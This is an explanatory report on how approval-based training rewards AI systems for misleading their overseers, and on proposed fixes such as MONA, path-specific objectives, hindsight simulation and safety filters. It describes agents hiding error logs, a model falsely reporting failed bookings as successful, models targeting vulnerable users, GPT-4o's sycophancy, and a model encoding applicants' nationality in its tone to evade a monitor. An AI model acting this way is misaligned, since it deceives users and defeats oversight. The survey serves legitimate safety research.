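Developers can get a similar effect without changing the model by having it write several responses and showing the user the highest-scoring one. With four responses and the same 20 per cent starting rate, the user sees an agreeing response 59 per cent of the time if every agreeing response outscores every correcting one. Planning by the model can't cause this increase, since the model hasn't changed. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often differed between agreeing and correcting responses, and that these differences changed the model's behaviour in every configuration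 they considered.

### When the reviewer sees only the log

A reviewer can also reward the wrong work by seeing too little of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a person who compares sequences of events after seeing only part of each. Let $G(\vec{s})$ be the true value of a sequence $\vec{s}$, and let $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$ be what the person observes of it. The person forms a belief $B$ about what happened and judges the sequence by its expected value under that belief:

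$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s}))}\left[G(\vec{s}')\right]$$

When each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of $G$. The person overestimates a sequence by $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ or underestimates it by $\max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, such as the truly best one:

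- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy increases the average overestimate and looks better to the person.
- **Overjustification:** the policy reduces the average underestimate, but its true value is lower.

One of their examples can produce either failure. An agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can stop there or try to install a second package. Success adds 10, and a failed installation subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failed installation this way subtracts 1 more. The reviewer sees only a log. If the log contains nothing about the second package, the agent may have stopped, or it may have failed and hidden the error.

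The table gives the average values in two situations. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time, and a reviewer who sees nothing about the package thinks a hidden failure is 50 per cent likely. In the second, it succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and the reviewer thinks a hidden failure is 90 per cent likely.

| What the agent does next | True value, first situation | Apparent value, first situation | True value, second situation | Apparent value, second situation |
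| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | 1 | -2 | 1 | -4.4 |
| Tries, and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | -2.5 | -2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | -3.4 | -2.86 |

With the less suspicious reviewer, the best policy is to attempt the installation and log any error, but training selects the policy that hides errors. The reviewer overestimates that policy by 1.5 on average, which is deceptive inflation. With the more suspicious reviewer, the best policy is to stop, but training selects an installation that usually fails, because a visible failure looks better to the reviewer than a log that might conceal one. The reviewer no longer underestimates the agent, but the true value falls from 1 to -2.5, which is overjustification. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

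Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur when three conditions hold: observations are deterministic, the policy RLHF selects isn't truly optimal, and RLHF wouldn't select the truly optimal policy used for comparison. The errors would cancel if the person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, much as the rational reviewer's beliefs average out in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

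Training can produce better policies if developers know what the person believes on seeing each log. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy, a version of RLHF that accounted for those beliefs chose the best policy in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In the first situation in the table, the agent trained this way still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so developers can't learn from the person's comparisons how much better an honest success is.

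The theory assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment. It therefore leaves out an important part of code review, the coding agent's description of its own work to the reviewer.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In a question-answering task, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and another from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In a programming task, a different model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose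 this reward because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

In the main study, thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

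| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward learned for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The acceptance rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't just reflect a different set of mistakes. Evaluators of programs made more errors on the trained model's work even though they spent slightly longer on it, so they hadn't become lazier.

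Training also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. When answering questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. On programming problems, its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. They could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the inaccurate reward seems to have caused much of the effect.

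### Was the reward realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how far this result applies to ordinary training. They found that the training code had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. According to GPT-4o, the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model was never given the passage. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, but training could still make the arguments more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

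They then reran the version with the general reward, using full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but withheld the full passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passages therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy. It is unclear whether the newer model or the reasoning stopped the fall, because the team didn't test them separately.

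In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replied that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates people who don't have time to check long sources. The second defence fits Lang and colleagues' theory, but it limits the claim to cases where the judge lacks the information needed to reward a correct answer. When right answers earn more reward than wrong ones and the model can find them, becoming more accurate may be the easiest way to win approval.

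The rerun only partly answers the original study. It didn't include human evaluators, so it can't show whether people became more likely to accept the answers that were still wrong, and it covered only one of the three settings. The programming result has held up better. About a third of the programming prompts were too long and were cut off at the end, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this part. In the forum version, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. Programming is also the setting closest to code review, where a hurried person runs a few simple tests.

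### Training on users' thumbs up

Chandna and colleagues accept that training an AI on approval can reward it for misleading people. One of them, Micah Carroll, had co-led an experiment on feedback from a model's own users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users in four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

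Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error earned poor ratings. In the therapy setting, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, rewarded the model for encouraging them, so it learned to do that.

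Williams and colleagues then changed the training so that only some therapy users rewarded encouragement. Even when these were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The training conversations described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted even when the conversations did not explicitly label them this way.

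An invented example shows how targeting vulnerable users can raise a model's approval. Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while everyone else approves only of caution. A model that is cautious with everyone gets 98 per cent approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2 per cent. A model that distinguishes the two groups gets 100 per cent. The team would see average approval rise by only 2 points over the cautious model, even though the new model treats every vulnerable user badly.

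One of the two main mitigations the researchers tried was to mix examples from existing safety datasets into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those scores could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

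The other mitigation used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was worse at recognising this, so these conversations could still earn a reward. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed.

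Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and simulated users can't show how many real people would reward such responses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in the risky-advice setting was unrealistic. The experiment still shows that a small group whose feedback differs from everyone else's can determine how a model treats people like them.

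Paid evaluators are usually harder to target than users, because the model has no information about them. A coding agent's reviewers are more like users, because the agent may have read months of their comments and could learn which of them approve changes without running the tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began rolling back to the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

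OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. It believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to how the model used memory and recent data may also have contributed. In its first statement, which a user quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

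Training had favoured responses that users liked, and the checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. A second check based on the same judgement is likely to miss the same mistakes. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response.

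OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. Its account is strong evidence that excessive agreement can get through a major developer's checks, but weaker evidence about the cause. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't report retraining the model without the user ratings to see how much they had contributed to the problem.

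### Selection and planning

A model may plan its influence by predicting how a person will respond, or training may simply select outputs that win approval, as with the agent that came to submit its weakest changes at busy times.

Wen and colleagues give evidence of selection. Programs written by their trained model passed tests that evaluators wrote later, and the researchers suggest that the model may have learned to predict those tests. But training on the simplest tests would also produce programs that handle simple inputs, even if the model never predicted what an evaluator would do. The researchers also probed the model's internal activity. A similar probe had identified bad code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but on Wen's models the probe did little better than chance. We would expect this result if the models had no internal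 representation of misleading anyone, though the probe could also have missed one.

The results of Williams and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their model adapted its behaviour to the user. When asked to reason before answering, it often expressed a willingness to manipulate people for their own good, and in rare cases it openly stated harmful aims. But selection can also teach a model to respond differently to different cues, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Training hadn't used the written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues found that this reasoning almost always justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They don't consider it proof of intent. Changing how a familiar type of user responds, as in the earlier test for intent, could help distinguish planning from habit, provided nobody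 retrains the model after the change.

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes selection by training and again at release, and offers no evidence that the model planned anything. By contrast, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. Researchers can use it to test methods for finding hidden objectives, but not to learn how often ordinary training produces them.

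The distinction affects where a team should look for the coding agent's misleading descriptions. Selection should make them most common on the kinds of changes where past reviewers rewarded them, so the team could find them by comparing approvals with later faults for each kind of change. An agent that planned for approval might also work out which changes the team would check and describe those honestly.

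## Training objectives meant to remove the reward for influence

Finding an agent's misleading descriptions after training is difficult, so researchers have looked for training objectives that do not reward the AI for changing the overseer's mind. Any such objective must specify whose judgement counts when the AI can change the person judging it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to specify this, using their model of a person whose standards change over time.

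### Eight objectives

In the table, a "version" of the person means the person in one of the cognitive states that the AI's actions could lead to.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Intuition | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The sum of each step's score, given by the person as they are at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | The AI gains by turning the person into someone who gives higher scores |
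| Final reward | The sum of all the steps' scores, given by the person as they are at the end | People judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence can pay even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The sum of all the steps' scores, given by the person as they were at the start | If later changes in the person don't affect the score, the AI has no reason to cause them | It can lock in the person's first views, or change the person as a side effect of satisfying them |
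| Natural-shift reward | The sum of each step's score, given by the person as they would probably have been by then without the AI | People change anyway, and the scoring should follow | The AI gets no credit for helping people improve beyond that, and may still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The real-time sum, using only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been | Rule out influence first, then satisfy the person | Often the AI can do little except nothing |
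| Myopic reward | The current step's score alone, given by the person as they are now | An AI that ignores the future has no reason to prepare the person for it | Influence can pay within one step, as clickbait does, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | The sum of all the steps' scores, given by one version of the person that the designers consider right | Some states of mind are better judges than others | Someone has to choose that version, and satisfying it can still change the person into another |
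| Unambiguous desirability | No single sum: every version must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one version and worse for none | The AI should leave no version worse off than if it didn't exist | If the versions disagree strongly, only inaction qualifies |

Ordinary RLHF can fit two of these rows, depending on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, it resembles the final-reward objective, because people rate a response after the whole response has affected them. If each response is a step, it resembles the myopic objective.

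### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

Suppose the ambitious Derek scores each year as a poet at 10, the disillusioned Derek scores it at -10, and both score any other year at 0. Only the -10 comes from the paper. A year of encouragement makes him a poet the following year. If the encouragement stops, he returns to his old life and his old ambition a year later.

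Constant encouragement over ten years gives Derek nine years as a poet. This scores 90 by his initial wishes, while doing nothing scores 0. An assistant trained on those wishes will encourage him every year, even though he spends nine of the ten wishing he were doing something else and the plan scores -90 by his wishes at the time. The assistant gets no reward from his disillusionment, which is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted. The natural-shift objective leads to the same plan, because Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the assistant.

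Under the final-reward objective, the assistant encourages Derek for nine years and stops in the tenth, so by the end he longs for poetry again and scores his nine miserable years at 90.

Unambiguous desirability avoids all this. If $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score that version $\theta$ of the person gives to policy $\pi$, the rule requires

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

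The disillusioned Derek gives even one year as a poet a negative score, so he vetoes any plan that would make him a poet, which leaves only inaction. Carroll and colleagues find this acceptable in Derek's case, but it means nobody ever encourages him to try being a poet.

The rule can permit influence. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and an assistant could talk Taylor into either. The cook and the teacher would each prefer their own career, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may recommend either career. Unlike the real-time sum, the rule doesn't require different versions' scores to be on the same scale, because each version compares the plan only with its own score for inaction.

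The weakness of this approach is that every version of the person the AI could bring about can veto its actions, including versions that would exist only if the AI manipulated the person. An AI that can change someone in more ways must satisfy more versions of them, so it may do less.

### Penalising predicted changes in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had earlier turned an idea like the natural-shift objective into a training method. They trained a model to predict how users' preferences change in response to what a recommender shows them, so they could estimate a new recommender's effect before deployment. They then trained recommenders with a penalty for moving users away from "safe" preferences, such as those the users started with or those they would have developed from random recommendations.

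In a simplified example with invented numbers, recommender A makes its users more extreme. They then score its content at 10, but would have scored the same content at 2 if A had not changed them. The corresponding scores for recommender B are 8 and 7. If training counts only the first score, it favors A. If it adds the second score with weight $w$, A gets $10 + 2w$ and B gets $8 + 7w$, so training favors B once $w$ exceeds 0.4.

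In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe preferences than those trained without it, whether they optimised for one step or many. Ranking the trained recommenders by the method's estimates gave the same order as ranking them by the simulated users' actual preferences.

Real users' preferences aren't known, so the method's estimates can't be checked against them. The method needs a choice model, which states how preferences lead to clicks, and predicting clicks accurately doesn't show that the inferred preferences are right. If the model wrongly predicts that users would have come to like A's content anyway, A's second score might rise from 2 to 8, and A would win at every weight. The choice of baseline is as debatable here as in defining influence. The penalty also discourages welcome changes. For example, a recommender gets little credit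 for introducing someone to a kind of music they would never otherwise have come to love.

### Leaving the route through the person out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't penalise changes in the person. Designers first label part of the state "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs are one example. Training then calculates the reward for each action as though the delicate state had developed as it would have under a default action. If $a$ is the agent's action, $\bar{a}$ the default and $Z$ the delicate state, the agent maximises

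$$U(a,\, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

where $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is the course $Z$ would have taken under the default.

Suppose the coding agent can submit careful work with a plain description or hastier work with a persuasive one. Once live, the careful change is worth 10 to the shop and the hasty one 7. The reviewer can't tell from the code which is which, and approves 60 per cent of plainly described changes and 95 per cent of persuasively described ones. Ordinary training values the careful change at $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ and the hasty one at $0.95 \times 7 = 6.65$, so it favours the hasty one. If the reviewer's opinion is the delicate state and a plain description is the default, training uses the 60 per cent approval rate for both changes. The values become 6 and 4.2, so training favours the careful change.

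Farquhar, Carey and Everitt prove that an agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state. The agent may still change that state by accident, as when its enormous submissions wear the reviewer out. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings have delicate states this stable, and cite the simulated recommender in Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's own paper as a counterexample.

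The method also removes the reward for useful messages. Suppose the agent discovers that a change would leak card numbers. A warning can help only by changing what the reviewer believes, but training calculates the outcome as though the reviewer had received the default message. If the default contains no warning, the agent gets no reward for sending one. If the default is a full and honest report, the agent loses no reward by leaving the warning out, because the calculation assumes that the reviewer read the full report. Developers would need a separate rule to require warnings.

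Nobody can observe a world in which an action affected the code but not the reviewer. For effects that span more than one step, experiments can't in general measure the values used in the objective, so developers have to calculate them from a causal model. If they leave out of the model that the agent also chooses when to submit, and that tired reviewers approve more, the agent keeps its incentive to submit late in the day.

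### Optimising one step at a time

A third method needs no model of how the person changes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, so that it learns no plan whose benefit comes later. Such an agent would normally be short-sighted. To prevent this, an overseer adds to each step's reward an estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent maximises

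$$r^{I}(s_t, a_t) + r^{A}(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval, given without seeing what the action led to. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

The coding agent described earlier could win the reviewer's lasting trust by starting with five tiny, flawless changes, each earning a reward of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.7. Under MONA, later rewards don't make up for the 0.5 lost on each change, so the agent won't learn this plan unless the overseer thinks a tiny change is worth an extra 0.5 for its own sake.

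One of the paper's experiments resembles an AI briefing a decision-maker. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time.

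The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. One Welsh applicant's summary reported a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary stressed how little disposable income the same figures left. The MONA model scored about as high as is possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

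The monitor may not be why the first model hid what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still encoded nationality in its tone.

In a second experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. If the task is to recognise isosceles triangles, for example, a program that always answers yes can pass ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles. The model given ordinary training learned to write such easy tests. Its programs scored well on them and badly on hidden tests. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer, which may have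 affected what it learned.

Approval must not depend on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy decided based on nationality, even though the copy was not told the nationality and had not been trained to cooperate. An overseer who approves of whatever turned out well could reward an agent for steering their decisions in the same way.

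MONA does not remove the agent's incentive to influence the overseer within a step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that the agent still has an instrumental control incentive over its current approval, and note that a flattering reply can still earn more than a truthful one. If a step is one submission, MONA removes the reward for slowly building trust but keeps the reward for a persuasive description. Developers can shorten the steps, which must be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

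An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a blunder, and training with MONA would probably never have produced that move. The agent still does at least as well as an expert if the overseer's approval correctly reflects how well that expert would do from the next situation onwards. But if the overseer approves of the wrong things, the agent learns to do them. In January 2025 MONA's developers advised against using it on the systems of the time, and proposed it for AI whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

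### Rating after simulated consequences

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the overseer's foresight, which MONA relies on. When people rate advice before acting on it, they are rating their own prediction of how things will turn out, and the advice has just shaped that prediction. RLHS therefore shows evaluators simulated consequences before they give a rating.

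The group includes Fisac, and its model keeps the hidden human state $z^{H}$ from the equations he wrote with Bajcsy. Let $U(s, z^{H})$ be the value that a person in state $z^{H}$ will get if the world is really in state $s$. The two kinds of rating are then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^{H}(z^{H})}\left[U(s, z^{H})\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\left[U(s, z^{H})\right]$$

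The first averages over the person's beliefs $b^{H}$, which the AI's words have helped form. The second averages over the beliefs $P^{W}$ of a separate simulator that hasn't read the conversation. The AI can still affect what the person does next, but it can't improve its rating by making the person too optimistic about the result.

In the main test, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. The true value was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and -1 if they bought an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when £400 would have been enough gave 0.8. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 comparisons made by a larger model playing the shopper.

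With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true value fell below zero. In one case, a shopper needed an 8K television and the chatbot falsely said that two of the three on offer were 8K. With simulated consequences, both measures rose, true value ended above zero, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions was suitable. Training with simulated consequences also beat immediate ratings in restaurant recommendations and course advice, and in a study with human participants.

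The chatbot can still gain from the simulator's existing mistakes, though not by misleading it. If one of those mistakes is that a certain brand never breaks down, training will reward the chatbot for recommending that brand. Evaluators also miss harms that appear after the simulation ends. The method discourages advice whose benefits the simulator can't predict, such as advice to take a course that a student will appreciate only years later.

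Farquhar, Varma and colleagues criticise RLHS, arguing that outcome-based feedback brings back rewards for multi-step plans, and they cite their variant of the loan experiment as an example. That experiment didn't test RLHS itself, and its measured outcome rewarded discrimination that nobody wanted, so an accurate view of the outcome made things worse. In the shop task, by contrast, evaluators saw an outcome close to what the shopper wanted. Hindsight therefore helps when the measured outcome captures what people care about, while MONA relies on an overseer who can predict well and resist persuasion. A coding agent's overseer might be unable to do either, since some bugs stay hidden for years and the agent writes the descriptions of its work.

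### Which influence to allow, and who decides

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt aim to remove every incentive to control a delicate state, partly because it may be unethical for designers to decide which political beliefs an AI should encourage. Carroll and colleagues reply that in some products, such as tutoring systems and therapy chatbots, influence is the main benefit. A therapy chatbot that always followed a client's initial wishes might keep encouraging the thoughts that made the client ill. Carroll and colleagues would allow influence that the person endorses, but designers would then have to decide when to ask the person.

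Philosophers have had this debate about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that make one option more likely. Paul and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objects that a nudge may work by changing that judgement, and requires the person's approval both before and after the nudge. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories would pass Paul and Sunstein's test but fail Pettigrew's. The same is true of the AI trainer's nudge to the tired Diana, although many people would want to allow it. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to whole policies and to every version of the person.

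Asking people in advance doesn't settle the matter either. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant follows the first instruction, it overrules her current request, but if it follows the second, people can't use an assistant to hold them to a resolution.

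In practice, developers often decide which states count as delicate, what to assume would have happened without the AI (the baseline), and which consequences the evaluator sees. Carroll and colleagues point out that developers face commercial pressures that often conflict with users' interests. A company that earns more when its users change has a reason to choose a baseline under which the change looks natural.

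Code review makes some of this easier, because the team can treat different kinds of influence differently. A reviewer could ask the agent for lessons on security flaws, and colleagues could then plant bugs to test whether the reviewer finds more of them. The reviewer's trust in the agent needs stricter treatment. A reviewer who trusts the agent too much will probably endorse that trust, both at the time and in hindsight, so the team can't rely on the reviewer's approval to decide whether the agent should have been rewarded for gaining that trust.

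## Safety filters that plan through the person's response

An agent trained on a good objective can still propose a harmful action. After training, a safety filter checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that would make failure unavoidable. Engineers already use such filters in self-driving cars, drones and walking robots. Bajcsy and Fisac propose extending them to AI systems that affect the world partly through people, such as a coding agent that sends requests to a reviewer.

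### When failure becomes certain

The failure set contains the states the system must never reach, such as a car crash or a leak of customers' card numbers. The safe set contains the states from which some policy can still avoid failure forever. Some states are in neither set, such as when a speeding car needs 75 metres to stop and has only 60 left.

In an example from *From Refusal to Recovery*, a shopping agent has a $50 limit and a cart of seven items priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99, for a total of $469.89. The agent can remove up to five items before checkout, so it must buy at least two. It fails only if it places an order for more than $50, so the initial cart isn't a failure yet.

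Suppose the agent removes the two cheapest items first.

| Step | Cart total | Removals left | Cheapest order still possible | Best margin under $50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $469.89 | 5 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| Remove the $14.47 item | $455.42 | 4 | $40.94 | $9.06 |
| Remove the $16.99 item | $438.43 | 3 | $57.95 | -$7.95 |

The second removal makes failure certain, although the agent still has three removals left. Both removals lower the cart's total, so a check of only the total after each step would approve them.

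In the paper, the small language model Llama-3.1-8B made a less obvious version of this mistake. It removed the items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. With two removals left, the cheapest order it could still reach was $50.99, 99 cents too much. Its final order came to $118.98.

The last column of the table gives the safety value, the best margin the agent can still secure. A state is in the safe set if its safety value is zero or more.

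### A game against the worst plausible person

Nobody else touches the cart, but a coding agent's results also depend on what the reviewer does. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore define safety through a game between the AI and an imagined person who always responds in the most dangerous way. The imagined person can choose only from $\hat{A}^{H}(z^{AI})$, the set of responses that the AI considers plausible. The margin $\ell(z^{AI})$ measures how far the situation is from failure, as far as the AI can tell, and is negative inside the failure set. The safety value is

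$$V(z^{AI}_0) = \max_{\pi^{AI}}\; \min_{\hat{\pi}^{H}}\; \min_{t \geq 0}\; \ell(z^{AI}_t)$$

The innermost minimum finds the moment when the situation comes closest to failure. The imagined person's policy $\hat{\pi}^{H}$ brings the situation as close to failure as possible at that moment, while the AI's policy keeps it as far away as possible. If $V$ is negative, the AI can't guarantee safety against every plausible response.

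This differs from training with a penalty for failure, which sums rewards, so enough good work can outweigh one leak of card numbers. The safety value depends only on the worst moment, so good work at other times can't offset the leak.

Computing $V$ over the whole future would be impractical, but it also satisfies a recursive equation that looks one step ahead:

$$V(z^{AI}) = \max_{a^{AI}}\; \min_{a^{H} \in \hat{A}^{H}(z^{AI})}\; \min\left\{\ell(z^{AI}),\; \mathbb{E}_{o^{AI}}\left[V\big(f^{AI}(z^{AI}, a^{AI}, a^{H}, o^{AI})\big)\right]\right\}$$

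The AI chooses an action, the imagined person picks the worst response, and the rule $f^{AI}$ gives the AI's next internal state. The value is the smaller of the current margin and the value of that next state. For a shopping cart, a program can compute this by working backwards from checkout through every possible cart. For conversations, Bajcsy and Fisac suggest approximating the solution with two neural networks that train against each other, one playing the AI and the other the imagined person.

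The equation uses the person's worst possible response but averages over what the AI might observe next. If the next state has a value of 1 with 99 per cent probability and -50 with 1 per cent probability, the average is 0.49 and the action counts as safe. A filter that must never allow failure would need to use the worst possible observation as well.

### The three parts of a filter

An AI that always followed the safest policy would be of little use, since the safest coding agent might never submit anything. A filter lets the agent pursue its task and intervenes only when necessary. It has three parts:

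- The fallback policy tries only to avoid failure. A coding agent's fallback might be to stop submitting changes and restore the last version that worked.
- The monitor checks whether the fallback policy would still succeed after the action the agent has proposed.
- The intervention rule lets the action through if it passes this check, and otherwise replaces it with one that does, such as the fallback's own action.

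Refusing to act isn't always a good fallback. An agent that stops halfway through converting a shop's customer records may leave the shop unable to take orders.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the fallback passes the monitor's safety check at the start, the filtered AI never enters its failure set, whatever the agent proposes and whichever plausible response the person chooses. The argument goes one step at a time. The filter allows an action only if the fallback will still work afterwards. If it blocks the action, it can use the fallback, which has already been shown to work. Either way, the AI begins the next step with a working fallback.

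The theorem requires the monitor to predict correctly whether the fallback will work, and the person to stay within the predicted set. It rules out only what the AI recognises as failure. The agent doesn't have to be well trained or have good aims. The fallback doesn't have to be especially good either, though a weak one keeps the agent within a smaller set of states and makes the filter intervene more often.

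### Protecting a reviewer's attention

A filter can also protect the reviewer's ability to oversee the agent. Suppose a reviewer has at most three units of attention. Each request uses one unit, and a pause of one step restores one. An urgent, risky change can arrive at any step, but never at two steps in a row, and the reviewer needs at least one unit to check it. Oversight fails if an urgent change arrives when the reviewer has no attention left.

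| Attention now | After a trivial request | After a pause | What the filter does with a trivial request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Allows it |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Allows it |
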